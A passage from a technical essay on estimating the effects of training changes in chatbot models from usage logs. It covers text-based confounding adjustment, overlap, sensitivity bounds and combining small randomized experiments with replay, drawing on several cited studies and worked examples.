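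A router that assigns chatbot messages to different models is more like the advertising system than a circle of friends. It may respond to signs of distress or difficulty in the latest message, while the analyst has only a coarse summary of the account. Gordon and colleagues suggest recording the information behind each decision and adding some randomness to the decisions, and both remedies would suit a router. Recording would be expensive for Facebook, which probably runs billions of auctions a day with hundreds of data points each, but a developer could store the router's score with each message at little extra cost.

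The score alone would not be enough if the router sent every message above some threshold to the same model, because there would be no overlap. Adjusting for the full text of long prompts can also remove overlap, if the text nearly reveals which model answered. The developer could restore overlap by ignoring the router for a random 1% of messages, where that is safe. Those messages would also serve as a small experiment for checking the adjusted estimate.

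## Prompt text as a stand-in for context

The prompt is usually the fullest record of what a user wanted, and it shapes the answer directly, unlike an account's age or subscription plan. To compare similar prompts, an analyst must first turn the text into features. The choice of features determines how much context the adjustment captures and whether the two models still have comparable uses.

### Turning text into features

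Suppose a user writes, "Be honest, is my novel any good? It took me ten years." An analyst could describe this prompt in four common ways:

- **Word counts** record how often each word appears and ignore the order.
- **Topics** are groups of words that tend to occur together. A topic model might describe this prompt as 70% writing and 30% personal life.
- **An embedding** is a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings.
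- **Labels** are a language model's answers to fixed questions about the prompt, such as whether the user wants reassurance.

A label for reassurance would be the kind of proxy in the flattery example. But labels capture only the context the analyst thought to ask about, while the other methods may pick up context nobody anticipated.

A compact description of a text can still leave out information needed for the adjustment. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) considers texts whose topic mixture captures all the confounding. Adjusting for an embedding then works if different topic mixtures always have different embeddings. If two mixtures share an embedding, the analyst may end up comparing a request for reassurance with a request for criticism. For embeddings from pre-trained models, the analyst has to assume that no two mixtures share an embedding, and a small number of dimensions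 does not guarantee this.

### Training a representation for adjustment

Instead of taking an embedding as it comes, an analyst can train one for the purpose. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, did this with BERT, an early language model. They trained it on three tasks at once:

1. predict the treatment from the text;
2. predict the outcome from the text, separately for each treatment;
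3. fill in words that the researchers had removed from the text.

Training minimises the sum of the errors on the three tasks. The first two teach the network to keep information relevant to the adjustment. The third preserves its general ability to process language, on the theory that people respond to what a text means, so the features that help in understanding it are also the likely confounders. The researchers then use the trained network's predictions to estimate the effect.

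Adjusting for only part of the information in a prompt can be enough, because a confounder has to influence both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a router sends distressed users to the new model, and both distress and the topic of the prompt affect flattery. If the topic has no influence on the routing, the analyst can ignore it and adjust only for distress. More generally, Veitch and colleagues proved that if adjusting for the full text would remove all the bias, so does adjusting for any representation that preserves either the propensity score or the expected outcome under each treatment. The theorem does not help if the text does not capture the confounding.

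Tests of the method used real texts with simulated outcomes, so the true effect was known. One dataset had 90,000 Reddit comments. The treatment was a label giving the author's gender, and the simulated score depended on the label and on which of three forums the comment came from. The other dataset had 11,778 computer science papers. The treatment was whether the paper contained a theorem, and the confounder was whether its title contained a fashionable term such as "neural". In place of the confounder, the methods used only the text of the comment or abstract. The table gives estimates based on the outcome model alone.

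| Features used for adjustment | Reddit (true effect 1.00) | Papers (true effect 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 0.14 |
| Word counts | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| Topics | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| BERT embeddings without further training | −15.0 | −0.25 |
| BERT trained on treatment and outcome | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| BERT trained on all three tasks | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The full method was the only one that did well on both datasets, though plain topics matched it on the papers. It was also sensitive to the choice of estimator. Adding the propensity score raised the Reddit estimate from 1.07 to 1.15, which left more than half of the original bias.

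The method helped most when the bias was large. With confounding ten times as strong, the raw Reddit estimate was 3.48 and the adjusted estimate was 1.14. But when confounding was weak and the outcomes were noisy, the raw estimate was almost correct at 0.99, and adjustment moved it to 1.50 with one estimator and 2.07 with the other. A developer who expects little confounding and a small effect could therefore make the estimate worse by adjusting for text.

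### Confounding outside the text

Veitch and colleagues also tested what happens when the text carries only part of the confounding. They first trained BERT to predict the real treatment from the text, which gave a propensity score ê for each comment. They then simulated new treatments with the propensity score e, where

logit e = (1 − p) · logit ê + p · ξ.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and ξ is random noise unrelated to the text. At p = 0 the text contains all the confounding, and as p rises more of the confounding comes from outside the text. The adjusted estimates became less accurate as p rose, but they were more accurate than the raw comparison at every value of p the researchers tried.

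They call the method robust to violations of its assumptions, but the test was favourable in one respect. The simulated outcome rose with the propensity score, so the confounding inside and outside the text always pushed the estimate in the same direction, and removing either part was bound to reduce the error. In real logs the two could offset each other. If context visible in the prompt raises the new model's apparent flattery rate by 6 points and context outside it lowers the rate by 5, the raw comparison is wrong by only 1 point, while perfect adjustment for the text would leave an error of 5 points.

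Real data don't show which case applies. When the researchers applied the method to actual acceptance decisions, the estimated effect of a fashionable title on the chance of acceptance changed from an increase of 8 points to a decrease of 3. Without an experiment, we can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

### How richer text destroys overlap

The tension between unconfoundedness and overlap is especially strong for text, because many weak clues can together reveal which model answered. Suppose the two models served equally many prompts, and each of many independent features appears in 55% of the new model's prompts and 45% of the old model's. With one feature, the best guess about which model answered is right 55% of the time. With 100 features, it is right 84% of the time, and about half of the prompts still have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. With 500 features, it is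 right 99% of the time, and only about 4% of prompts fall in that range.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, worked out how demanding overlap becomes as features accumulate. They studied strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Many modern estimators, including the usual doubly robust ones, need this condition for their guarantees. If the two models served equally many uses, strict overlap implies that

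(1/p) Σ |m₁ₖ − m₀ₖ| ≤ √(λB / p), with B = 1/[η(1 − η)] − 4.

Here p is the number of features, m₁ₖ and m₀ₖ are the averages of feature k over uses of the new and old models, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is large when the features are strongly correlated.

For independent features with a variance of 1, λ is 1. If η is 0.1, ten features can differ between the models by up to 0.84 standard deviations on average. For 768 features, the length of a BERT embedding, the limit falls to 0.10. With that many independent features, assuming strict overlap is almost the same as assuming that the two models served the same mix of prompts. The bound is looser for real embeddings because their dimensions are correlated.

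Overlap can hold with any number of features if they are related to the choice of model only through a simple hidden cause. In the flattery example, the new model served 80% of the people who wanted reassurance and 20% of the rest. If the proxies carry no other information about the model, the propensity score stays between 0.2 and 0.8, however many of them are used. Scores near 0 or 1 would therefore mean that the text must be revealing the model in some other way.

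An analyst can measure the problem by training a classifier to predict the model from the prompt. If the classifier misclassifies a share r of new prompts, then at most r/α of the prompts have propensity scores between α and 1 − α. For example, an error rate of 2% means at most 20% of prompts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Trimming the rest would discard at least four fifths of the log, and the remaining prompts may be unusual.

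### Removing clues about the model

Some prompt text shows which model received it without affecting the behaviour of interest. A prompt might mention the new model's name, or a button that appeared in the app on the day of the release. These clues behave like instrumental variables, so leaving them out of the adjustment improves overlap and avoids the extra bias they can cause.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, study a related problem in which the treatment is itself a property of the text, such as a positive tone in a review. They propose deleting the words that reveal the treatment before computing any features. They prove that if the remaining text is related to the treatment only through the true confounders, the propensity scores stay within the range that those confounders allow. In their simulations, this produced less bias than using the full text.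 They warn against erasing from an embedding everything that predicts the treatment, because confounders also predict the treatment and would be erased too.

A developer has to decide which clues to the model's identity are safe to delete from the prompt text. The model's name probably is, unless people who mention it also want different things. Product instructions that changed on release day also identify the model, but they may affect its answers. Deleting them would make the propensity scores look less extreme, but the estimated effect of training would still include any effect of the instructions.

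Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, avoid choosing words by hand. They reduce each text to two numbers, the predicted outcome under each treatment. For a chatbot prompt, these would be the probability of a flattering answer from the old model and from the new one. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model to predict both outcomes from the text, using cross-fitting.
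2. Estimate the propensity score from the two predictions alone.
3. Combine the predictions and the propensity score in a doubly robust estimator.

Text that reveals the treatment without helping to predict the outcome does not affect the two numbers. The propensity score is also much easier to estimate from these two numbers than from the full text.

Gui and Veitch tested their method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was whether a review gave five stars or only one or two, the confounder was whether the product was a CD, and they simulated the outcome. They compared their method with an earlier one from *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020), which uses the predicted outcomes without a propensity score. Across eight settings with a true effect of 0 or 1, the earlier method's average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.56, and theirs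 from 0.002 to 0.11. Their method was more accurate in seven of the eight. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 57% to 87% of the time, but the earlier method's intervals almost never did.

This approach is weak because it depends entirely on the outcome predictions. If the language model overlooks a confounder, the two numbers omit it, and the propensity score in step 2 can't adjust for it. The estimator therefore loses much of the protection that double robustness usually provides. For a rare failure, the predictions may be close to zero for every prompt, and the method could then adjust for almost nothing.

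### Using pre-trained embeddings

Training a representation for every question takes a lot of compute, and small logs may not have enough data for it. In *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) asked when an existing embedding is good enough. They require first that adjusting for the embedding gives the same average effect as adjusting for the full text. Their second requirement concerns the statistical model that uses the embedding.

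LASSO and decision trees are poorly suited to embeddings. LASSO tries to keep a few coordinates, and decision trees split on one coordinate at a time. This can work well for a table of word counts, where each column has a meaning and a few words may account for most of the confounding. The individual coordinates of an embedding have no such meaning. Rotating the embeddings changes every coordinate but preserves the information, so a confounder that depended on three coordinates before the rotation may depend on all 768 afterwards.

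Schulte and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT embeddings of 50,000 film reviews. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether the review was positive. A doubly robust estimator with ordinary linear models recovered the true effect. The same estimator with LASSO or random forests had a strong negative bias, as did the raw comparison. When they simulated more complicated confounding in chest X-rays, a neural network for the outcome worked well and random forests again failed.

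This limits what developers can borrow from the medical and software studies. LASSO did well there with thousands of diagnosis codes and words, and boosted trees did best on the Windows data, but each of those features had its own meaning. With embeddings, a developer should start with linear models or neural networks.

The good result for linear models seems to contradict the estimate of −15 that Veitch and colleagues got from BERT embeddings without further training. The two teams used the embeddings differently, which may explain the gap. Veitch and colleagues added up the embeddings of all the words in a document, and their estimators had no doubly robust correction. Schulte and colleagues used BERT's single summary embedding for each review and found that estimators without the correction were biased in their test too.

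Pre-training is most useful when data are scarce. With 500 X-rays, an estimator using a pre-trained network was unbiased, while one that trained a network from scratch was biased. Pre-trained representations may also have fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. The X-ray representations had 1,024 coordinates but varied in only about 12 independent directions.

### When context is known for only some uses

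Sometimes an analyst knows the full context for one set of cases but has only text for the cases of interest. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical chatbot. Its developers can estimate drug effects from detailed hospital records, but its users only describe their symptoms. Estimating the effects from such descriptions alone would give biased answers, because two patients who both write "I feel dizzy" may differ in ways that influenced which drugs their doctors prescribed.

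The solution is to estimate the effect with the full context first, and bring in the text afterwards. If τ(U) is the effect in context U, then the effect among people who write the text w is

τ(w) = E[τ(U) | text = w].

In the flattery example, the new model lowers the flattery rate by 10 points for people who want reassurance and by 4 points for others. Of the uses where the proxy W equals 1, 80% come from people who want reassurance, so the effect among those uses is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−4) = −8.8 points. Comparing the two models on uses where W equals 1, without knowing U, gave +3.6 points.

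Ma and colleagues follow this logic in three stages. First, they use the full records to calculate a doubly robust estimate of the effect for each patient. These estimates are noisy but correct on average. Second, they have a language model write a description of each patient from the record, since the records contain no messages from patients. Third, they train a model to predict the estimated effects from the descriptions.

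They tested the method on records of 19,435 patients from a stroke trial and 38,597 from an intensive care database, again with simulated outcomes. Compared with the best method that learned from text alone, the error in the estimated effects for individual patients fell from 0.192 to 0.116 in the stroke data and from 0.274 to 0.179 in the intensive care data. However, a language model wrote the descriptions used for both training and testing. Real patients may leave out details a language model would mention, so the improvement could be smaller in practice.

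Developers could create the same situation deliberately by asking a random sample of users what they wanted from the conversation. If the answers capture the missing context, the developer can estimate the effect properly in the sample and learn how it varies with the prompt. They would not need synthetic descriptions, because the sample includes real prompts. The result would apply to other users only if the same wording reflects the same mix of purposes among them. For example, psychologists may use a prompt for research that users of a companionship app usually send when they are distressed.

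### Comparing text representations

Without such a sample, an analyst still has to choose between word counts, topics, embeddings and labels. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, propose comparing them on two measures. Fidelity is the average squared error when predicting the outcome from the treatment and the text features:

σ² = E[(Y − μ(A, X))²].

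Overlap is the average squared weight that the estimator gives to each case:

ν² = E[w²].

Lower values of σ² and ν² are better. A representation that leaves out relevant text usually has a higher σ², and one that nearly reveals the treatment has a higher ν², because a few cases get very large weights. The possible bias scales with σν in the sensitivity bound that Microsoft's researchers used for the Windows feature. Lin and colleagues therefore rank representations by the estimated effect divided by σν, and treat a higher value as more robust.

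Fidelity is only an indirect measure of how much context is missing, because σ² also includes randomness in the model's answers. If a model flatters at random in 30% of its answers to the same prompt, no description of the prompt can reduce σ² below 0.21. Fidelity is useful for comparing representations on the same log, but there is no universal threshold for a good value.

In a test with Amazon reviews and simulated outcomes, the researchers adjusted for two to nine categories of words. As they added categories, σ² fell, ν² rose and the estimates moved closer to the truth. The gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap, but nine categories are far fewer features than most embeddings have.

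The researchers also tried to use Reddit posts to reproduce the result of a clinical trial comparing two weight-loss drugs, tirzepatide and semaglutide. The posts came from people who had taken one of the drugs, and the outcome was whether they had lost more than 5% of their body weight. The 95% interval for every estimate included both the trial's result and zero, so we can't tell from this test which representation is best. The overlap measure, ν², was much higher for one embedding, MPNet, than for any other representation, which indicates poor overlap. Reducing MPNet and another embedding to 200 dimensions improved their overlap with little change in fidelity, and moved both estimates into the trial's 95% interval.

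Two of the simpler representations had the highest robustness scores. One consisted of seven labels about the user's health that GPT-3.5 had assigned to each post. The researchers left out three further labels from which the weight loss could be calculated directly. The other representation used an embedding to score how well each post matched each category on a fixed list, such as exercise or healing. For prompt logs, a modest number of meaningful labels seems a sensible starting point, with an embedding to check whether they miss something important. The labelling model should see only the prompt, since labels based on the answer would be post-treatment features.

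### A range instead of a single estimate

Even a good representation omits something, and what it omits may change when a model moves to new users. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derived a bound for this case. The analyst has graded answers from one population of texts, the source, and wants to know how often the same model will fail on another, the target. Standard adjustment gives more weight to source texts that resemble the target and produces a single number, L. If omitted variables also differ between the populations, the true failure rate can be as high as

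L + ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

The inputs are similar to those of the earlier sensitivity bound, but here they describe a change of population instead of a choice of treatment:

- σ is the typical error when predicting failures from the text features.
- ν² is the average squared weight on the source texts. It equals 1 if the features have the same distribution in both populations and grows as they diverge.
- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in failures that the omitted variables explain.
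- C_D² is the proportional increase in ν² that would result from including the omitted variables in the weights.
- ρ measures how closely the omitted variables' influence on failures matches their change between the populations.

The analyst can calculate σ and ν from the texts and grades, but has to assume a value for the product ρC_YC_D, the strength of the omitted variables. Suppose the adjusted forecast for a new product is that 10% of answers will be flattering, with σ = 0.3 and ν = 1.2. If the strength is 0.1, the forecast could be wrong by up to 0.1 × 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, in either direction, so the bound gives a range from 6.4% to 13.6%.

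Lin and colleagues first applied the bound to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics. The source was MATH, a well-known set of problems that the model had probably seen in training. The targets were two sets of altered problems, one with superficial changes such as different numbers, and one with changes that required a different solution. Standard adjustment overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both targets, and by more on the harder set. As the researchers raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the worst-case forecast eventually reached the true result.

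The experiment also shows that overlap can look good because a representation misses a relevant difference. Most of the simpler representations did not capture the change in logic that made the problems harder, so the original and harder problems appeared to overlap almost perfectly, with ν² close to 1. GPT-4.1's own representation captured the change, so its ν² was much higher. With it, weaker omitted variables could explain the gap than with any other representation. A developer who finds excellent overlap between two models' prompts should therefore check that the text features can detect differences that matter, for example by testing whether they separate prompts that human readers have labelled as distressed from the rest.

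In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained small models to minimise the worst-case error instead of the adjusted error. On a dataset of emotional sentences, this improved performance on the target most when they assumed a strength of about 0.8. On a dataset of hate speech from two social media sites, the best value was about 0.06 and performance declined at higher values, so no default value would suit both datasets. In the flattery forecast above, a strength of 0.06 would give a range from about 8% to 12%, while 0.8 would give 0% to 39%.

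Lin and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible strength for the omitted variables by comparing the features with a richer representation of the same text, or by removing some features to see how much changes. Both checks measure only information in the text, so they can't reveal the influence of a user's history or purpose if the prompt contains no trace of it. A developer who can grade a random sample of answers from the new product can instead measure its failure rate directly. The developer can then use the gap between that rate and the adjusted forecast to judge how strong the omitted variables are likely to be in similar products.

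The bound applies to one model's performance, but a developer could adapt it to the effect of training by replaying the source prompts on both models and using the difference between their answers as the outcome. Suppose the new model's rate of flattering answers is 7 percentage points lower after adjustment for the target's mix of prompts, with σ = 0.5 and ν = 1.2. Omitted variables with a strength of 0.12 would then be enough to make the sign of the effect in the new product uncertain.

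## Usage logs in which people chose the model

Adjusting for prompt text does not remove the bias if people who send the same prompt want different things, and what they want affects both which model they choose and how they rate its answer. Many products let users choose a model, and these choices are not random. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index that users tended to choose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for tasks that normally pay higher wages. According to The Decoder, 55% of paying users chose Opus for coding and 45% chose it for educational tasks.

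In the same data, experienced users succeeded about four percentage points more often than newer ones, even after adjustment for the task and other recorded features. If experienced users also choose stronger models more often, their skill makes those models look better than they are.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) proved in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small randomized experiment combined with replay can correct this kind of bias. They also tested how much the biased log can still contribute.

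### A hidden taste for concise prose

Jin and Syrgkanis describe the problem with five variables:

- X, the recorded context, which includes everything the model reads;
- U, the user's hidden state;
- A, the model that the user chose;
- M, the output;
- Y, the rating.

The context and the user's state influence which model the user chooses. The output depends on the context, the model and chance. The rating depends on the context, the output and the user's state. The graph has no direct connection from the user's state to the output or from the model to the rating, so the user's state affects the output only through the choice of model, and the model affects the rating only through the output.

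Their example is a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it, and rates its summaries more favourably. Suppose half of readers like concise prose and half prefer more detail. The table shows invented figures for how often they would give a summary a thumbs-up.

| | Readers who like concise prose | Readers who prefer detail | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 90% | 30% | 60% |
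| Long summary | 60% | 70% | 65% |

A developer has trained a new model that writes a short summary 90% of the time, while the old model does so 10% of the time. Across all users, the approval rate is 60% for short summaries and 65% for longer ones. If everyone used the new model, its approval rate would be 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 65 = 60.5%. If everyone used the old model, its approval rate would be 64.5%, so the true effect of the training is −4 percentage points.

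If readers choose the model themselves, 80% of those who like concise prose pick the new one, as do 20% of the others. In the resulting log, 76.4% of the new model's summaries get a thumbs-up, compared with 65.4% of the old model's, a raw difference of 11 percentage points.

### Why controlling for the prompt and the output fails

Suppose all these readers asked for a summary of the same article, so that the prompt is identical, and the analyst also compares summaries of the same length. The log then contains these approval rates:

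| | Chose the new model | Chose the old model | All logged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 78% | 42% | 74.4% |
| Long summary | 62% | 68% | 67.4% |

Short summaries get 36 points more approval when the new model wrote them, although the two models' short summaries are equally good. The difference arises entirely because most people who chose the new model like short summaries and most people who chose the old one do not.

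Pooling the two models' ratings for each length gives an estimate that is closer to the truth than the raw comparison but still has the wrong sign. Short summaries come mostly from the new model, so they mostly reach readers who like them. Their logged approval is therefore 74.4%, well above the 60% they would get if all readers rated them. If the analyst uses the pooled ratings to score replayed outputs, the new model gets 73.7% and the old one 68.1%, a difference of +5.6 points.

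In an appendix, Jin and Syrgkanis state the general result. Let r*(x, m) be the average rating that output m would get in context x if chance decided who received which model. In a log where the choice depended on U,

E[Y | X = x, M = m, log] ≠ r*(x, m) in general,

because the output is evidence about which model wrote it, and the model is evidence about who chose it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) traces confounding in logged decisions to the same source: hidden context is distributed differently among cases that received a given action than among all cases with the same recorded features.

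The bias also matters when developers train models on logged ratings. In the example, a model trained on the ratings would learn to write short summaries, although readers as a whole prefer long ones. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) found that models fine-tuned directly on logged outcomes can learn spurious correlations. Loghmani's remedy removes the influence of known confounders from the reward, so it would not help with a taste that nobody recorded. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) also identifies users' differing objectives as a source of confounding in preference data.

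### How an experiment and replay recover the effect

For a small number of uses, the developer overrides the user's choice, assigns a model at random and collects the rating. The developer also replays each model on stored contexts. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources together identify each model's value under five assumptions:

1. In the experiment, chance alone decides which model a user gets.
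2. Replay produces the same distribution of outputs as real use, and any output that it produces could also have occurred in the experiment.
3. A given user would rate a given output in the same way whether it came from the log, from the experiment or from a general release.
4. Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's hidden state has no influence on the output.
5. The contexts in the experiment are representative of the contexts for which the developer wants the answer.

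The proof takes four steps. In the experiment, the model is independent of U given X, by the first assumption. By the fourth, the output carries no further information about U once the context and the model are known. Together these imply

U ⫫ (A, M) | X,

so the people who rated a particular output in the experiment are a fair sample of the people who send that prompt. Their average rating is therefore r*(x, m). In the example, this gives 60% for short summaries and 65% for long ones.

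The third assumption then lets the developer use these scores for a general release. In the third step, the developer averages the scores over each model's replayed outputs:

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], with M drawn by replaying model a on context x.

For the new model this is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 65 = 60.5%. Averaging q(x, a) over contexts gives the model's overall value μ(a), and the fifth assumption ensures that these are the right contexts. The effect of the training is μ(1) − μ(0) = −4 points, and the proof does not use the biased log.

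Replay is also not strictly necessary for estimating the overall value of a model that took part in the experiment, because randomization already makes the average rating of each model's outputs unbiased. Replay makes the estimate more precise by sharing ratings between models, since a rating of a short summary is informative about both models, whichever one wrote it. With 200 randomized ratings in the example, the standard error of the difference is 6.8 points with simple averages and 5.5 points with replay. Simple averages would need about 310 ratings to match that precision. Even with replay, the developer would need about 1,500 ratings to reduce the standard error to 2 points.

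Replay may be more valuable for evaluating a third model. The theorem covers only models in the experiment, but the same reasoning works for another model if its outputs resemble those people have already rated. The developer could then score the new model without running another experiment.

### Using the log to reduce error

Experiments are small because overriding people's choices disrupts their work, and small experiments give noisy scores. A log may hold thousands of times as many ratings. These are biased, but they may still show that readers dislike invented facts or that clear summaries do better than muddled ones. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the scores:

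- **Experiment only** fits a model of the ratings to the randomized data.
- **Log only** fits the same kind of model to the logged data.
- **Representation** uses additional labels in the log to learn a compact description of each output, then fits the experiment's ratings to that description.
- **Grounded correction** starts with the model fitted to the log, uses the experiment to estimate its bias, and subtracts some or all of that estimate.
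- **Pooling** fits one model to both sources at once.
- **Pooled correction** starts with the model fitted to the log, then fits its remaining errors to both sources.

The grounded correction follows *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018), which proposed combining a large confounded dataset with smaller experimental data. The bias may follow a simpler pattern than the ratings, so a small experiment may be enough to learn it. But a noisy experiment can lead to overcorrection. If the log's scores are 5 points too high and the estimated bias is 12 points, subtracting all 12 leaves the scores 7 points too low. Subtracting half leaves them only 1 point too low, so the method also uses the experiment to choose how much of the correction to apply.

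Pooling minimises

(1 − λ) × (average squared error in the experiment) + λ × (average squared error in the log),

plus a penalty for large coefficients. At λ = 0 it ignores the log and at λ = 1 it ignores the experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis choose λ by leaving some of the models out of the experimental data and checking which value best predicts their average ratings.

### Tests on news summaries

The main test used 48 news articles and 20 summarization systems, most of them built by giving different prompts to two Gemma 3 models. An automatic judge scored every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The researchers invented four types of user who weight these qualities differently. They created both the log and the experiment by resampling the scored summaries, and varied how strongly a user's type influenced the choice of system. The articles, summaries and judgements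 were real, but nobody chose a model or rated its output as a user.

The researchers measured success by regret, which for each test article is the score of the best available summary minus the score of the summary the method recommends. If the best summary scores 0.80 and the recommended one scores 0.77, the regret is 0.03. They averaged regret over the test articles and over 30 random repetitions.

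The 48 settings combined six strengths of confounding, two sizes of log, two sizes of experiment and two ways of turning the judge's scores into ratings. The last column of the table shows how much higher each method's regret was, on average, than the best method's in the same setting.

| Method | Average rank of six | Times in the top three | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 2.04 | 43 | 4.8% |
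| Log only | 2.83 | 32 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 32 | 8.8% |
| Grounded correction | 3.21 | 26 | 7.9% |
| Pooled correction | 4.40 | 9 | 24.0% |
| Representation | 5.62 | 2 | 77.6% |

The next table shows how regret varied with the amount of data when each user's rating was a weighted average of the four scores.

| Method | 2,000 logged, 20 randomized | 2,000 logged, 200 randomized | 20,000 logged, 20 randomized | 20,000 logged, 200 randomized |
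|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Grounded correction | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Representation | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |

With 2,000 logged uses and only 20 randomized ratings, one per system on average, the best methods that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. These differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so the log's size should not affect it, yet its regret with 20 ratings was 0.0170 at this log size and 0.0140 at another. Chance can therefore account for much of the log's apparent advantage.

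The uncorrected log alone tied for the lowest regret in the first column, probably because the simulated users mostly agreed. When everyone gives some weight to all four qualities, nearly anyone will rate a good summary highly, so it matters little who does the rating. The second way of computing ratings made users differ more. Each cared almost entirely about one quality, and only summaries above a high threshold got good ratings. The experiment alone then had the lowest average regret of the methods reported, at 0.038, compared with 0.042 for pooling and 0.048 for the log alone.

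The representation method did worst because its description of the summaries left out most of what the ratings depended on, explaining only 16% of the variation in the target scores. Adding more randomized ratings cannot make up for the missing information.

### Choosing a model or measuring an effect

Regret measures how well a method picks a system for each article, but a developer who wants to know what training changed needs accurate average values. The methods ranked quite differently on that measure, and the representation method, which had the worst regret, had the most accurate averages. With 20,000 logged uses and between 100 and 800 randomized ratings, its typical error in a system's average value was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for both pooling and the log alone, and 0.084 for the experiment alone. One possible explanation is that it predicted similar values for all the systems,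 which is nearly correct if the systems are similar but is little help in choosing between them.

Adding a doubly robust correction from the experiment reduced the log-only method's error from 0.048 to 0.031 with 800 randomized ratings, but raised the experiment-only method's error from 0.109 to 0.250 with 100 ratings. Those 100 ratings covered 20 systems, so each correction relied on about five ratings. A developer comparing only an old and a new model would have about 50 ratings for each, so the correction would be far less noisy.

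A separate simulation, in which the researchers generated the ratings from a known formula, shows that a larger log can also increase regret. They report which method had the lowest regret in each setting and by how much. With 100 randomized ratings and strong confounding, the log alone had lower regret than the experiment when it contained 2,000 uses, but higher regret when it contained 20,000. The experiment's regret was the same in both cases, so the log-only regret must have risen by at least 0.0019. The model may have learned the bias more precisely from the larger log.

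### Tests on coding agents

Jin and Syrgkanis ran a second test on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They used one stored patch for each pair of problem and agent. The rating depended on whether the patch fixed the bug, how large it was, how localised its changes were, and how closely it kept to the issue. They again simulated the choices and the experiment, this time with 2,000 logged uses and 100 randomized ratings.

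The representation method had 0.004 lower regret than the best method that used logged ratings when ratings ignored whether the patch worked, but 0.042 higher regret when ratings gave full weight to a successful fix. The representation method had learned its description from statistics about the patches. These statistics explained 35% of the variation in the first kind of rating and only 8% in the second.

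Before relying on a representation, a developer can check for this problem by testing how well the representation predicts ratings in randomized data held out from fitting. Features that work for measuring style may be useless for measuring whether the model's work is correct.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers single answers from a model that keeps no unrecorded memory. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on both the first answer and what the user wants, so U influences every later output. A developer could still randomize the model for one answer mid-conversation and treat the earlier turns as context, but the theorem would then apply only to that answer.

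Memory causes the same problem if the log omits it. For example, a product might add the stored note "prefers short answers" to the model's input. Recording the note as part of the context solves this for a single answer. Replay also has to reproduce the real conditions of use, which is hard for agents that use tools and for models that recognise tests.

The theorem also does not extend to contexts outside the experiment. For example, a company might exclude business customers or people in distress from random assignment, leaving it with no unbiased ratings for them. If the experiment includes every kind of context but in the wrong proportions, reweighting can correct the proportions. But volunteers may rate the same output for the same prompt differently from other users, and reweighting by prompt does not correct for that.

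The third assumption can fail if people know which model they are using. A user who chose the new model and got the old one may give a lower rating out of annoyance. The model's name, speed and price can also affect satisfaction independently of the text. Hiding the model's name during the experiment would reduce some of these effects, but the ratings would then omit reactions to the name that might matter after release.

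A few hundred randomized ratings are too few to show how users would rate rare failures. If a model deletes a user's files once in 100,000 tasks, the ratings will almost certainly contain no example.

### Outcomes that do not depend on the user

The problem is much easier if the outcome is a property of the output itself. Suppose the developer wants to know how training changed the length of summaries. In the log, 90% of the new model's summaries and 10% of the old model's are short. These figures are correct even though readers chose their own model, because their taste influenced who received each summary but not its length.

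If a fixed grader uses only the context and the output, then U cannot affect the grade, and the logged grade for any output equals r*(x, m). The developer can then grade replayed outputs, or adjust a complete log for context, without asking any users.

Many behaviours only partly meet this condition. The log records whether an agent deleted a file, but it may not record whether the user wanted the file deleted. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that a repository's difficulty may affect both which coding assistant a developer uses and whether the patch succeeds. Tests determine whether a patch works if the recorded context includes the whole repository, but the difficulty remains hidden if the context includes only the developer's message.

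One way to reduce dependence on the user is to have experts grade the outputs. This is expensive, so Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, combine a few expert grades with many cheap preference ratings. For a query q, let m(q) be the average advantage of an expensive model over a cheap one according to experts, and η(q) the same advantage according to ordinary raters or an automatic judge. The method estimates the difference,

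Δ(q) = m(q) − η(q),

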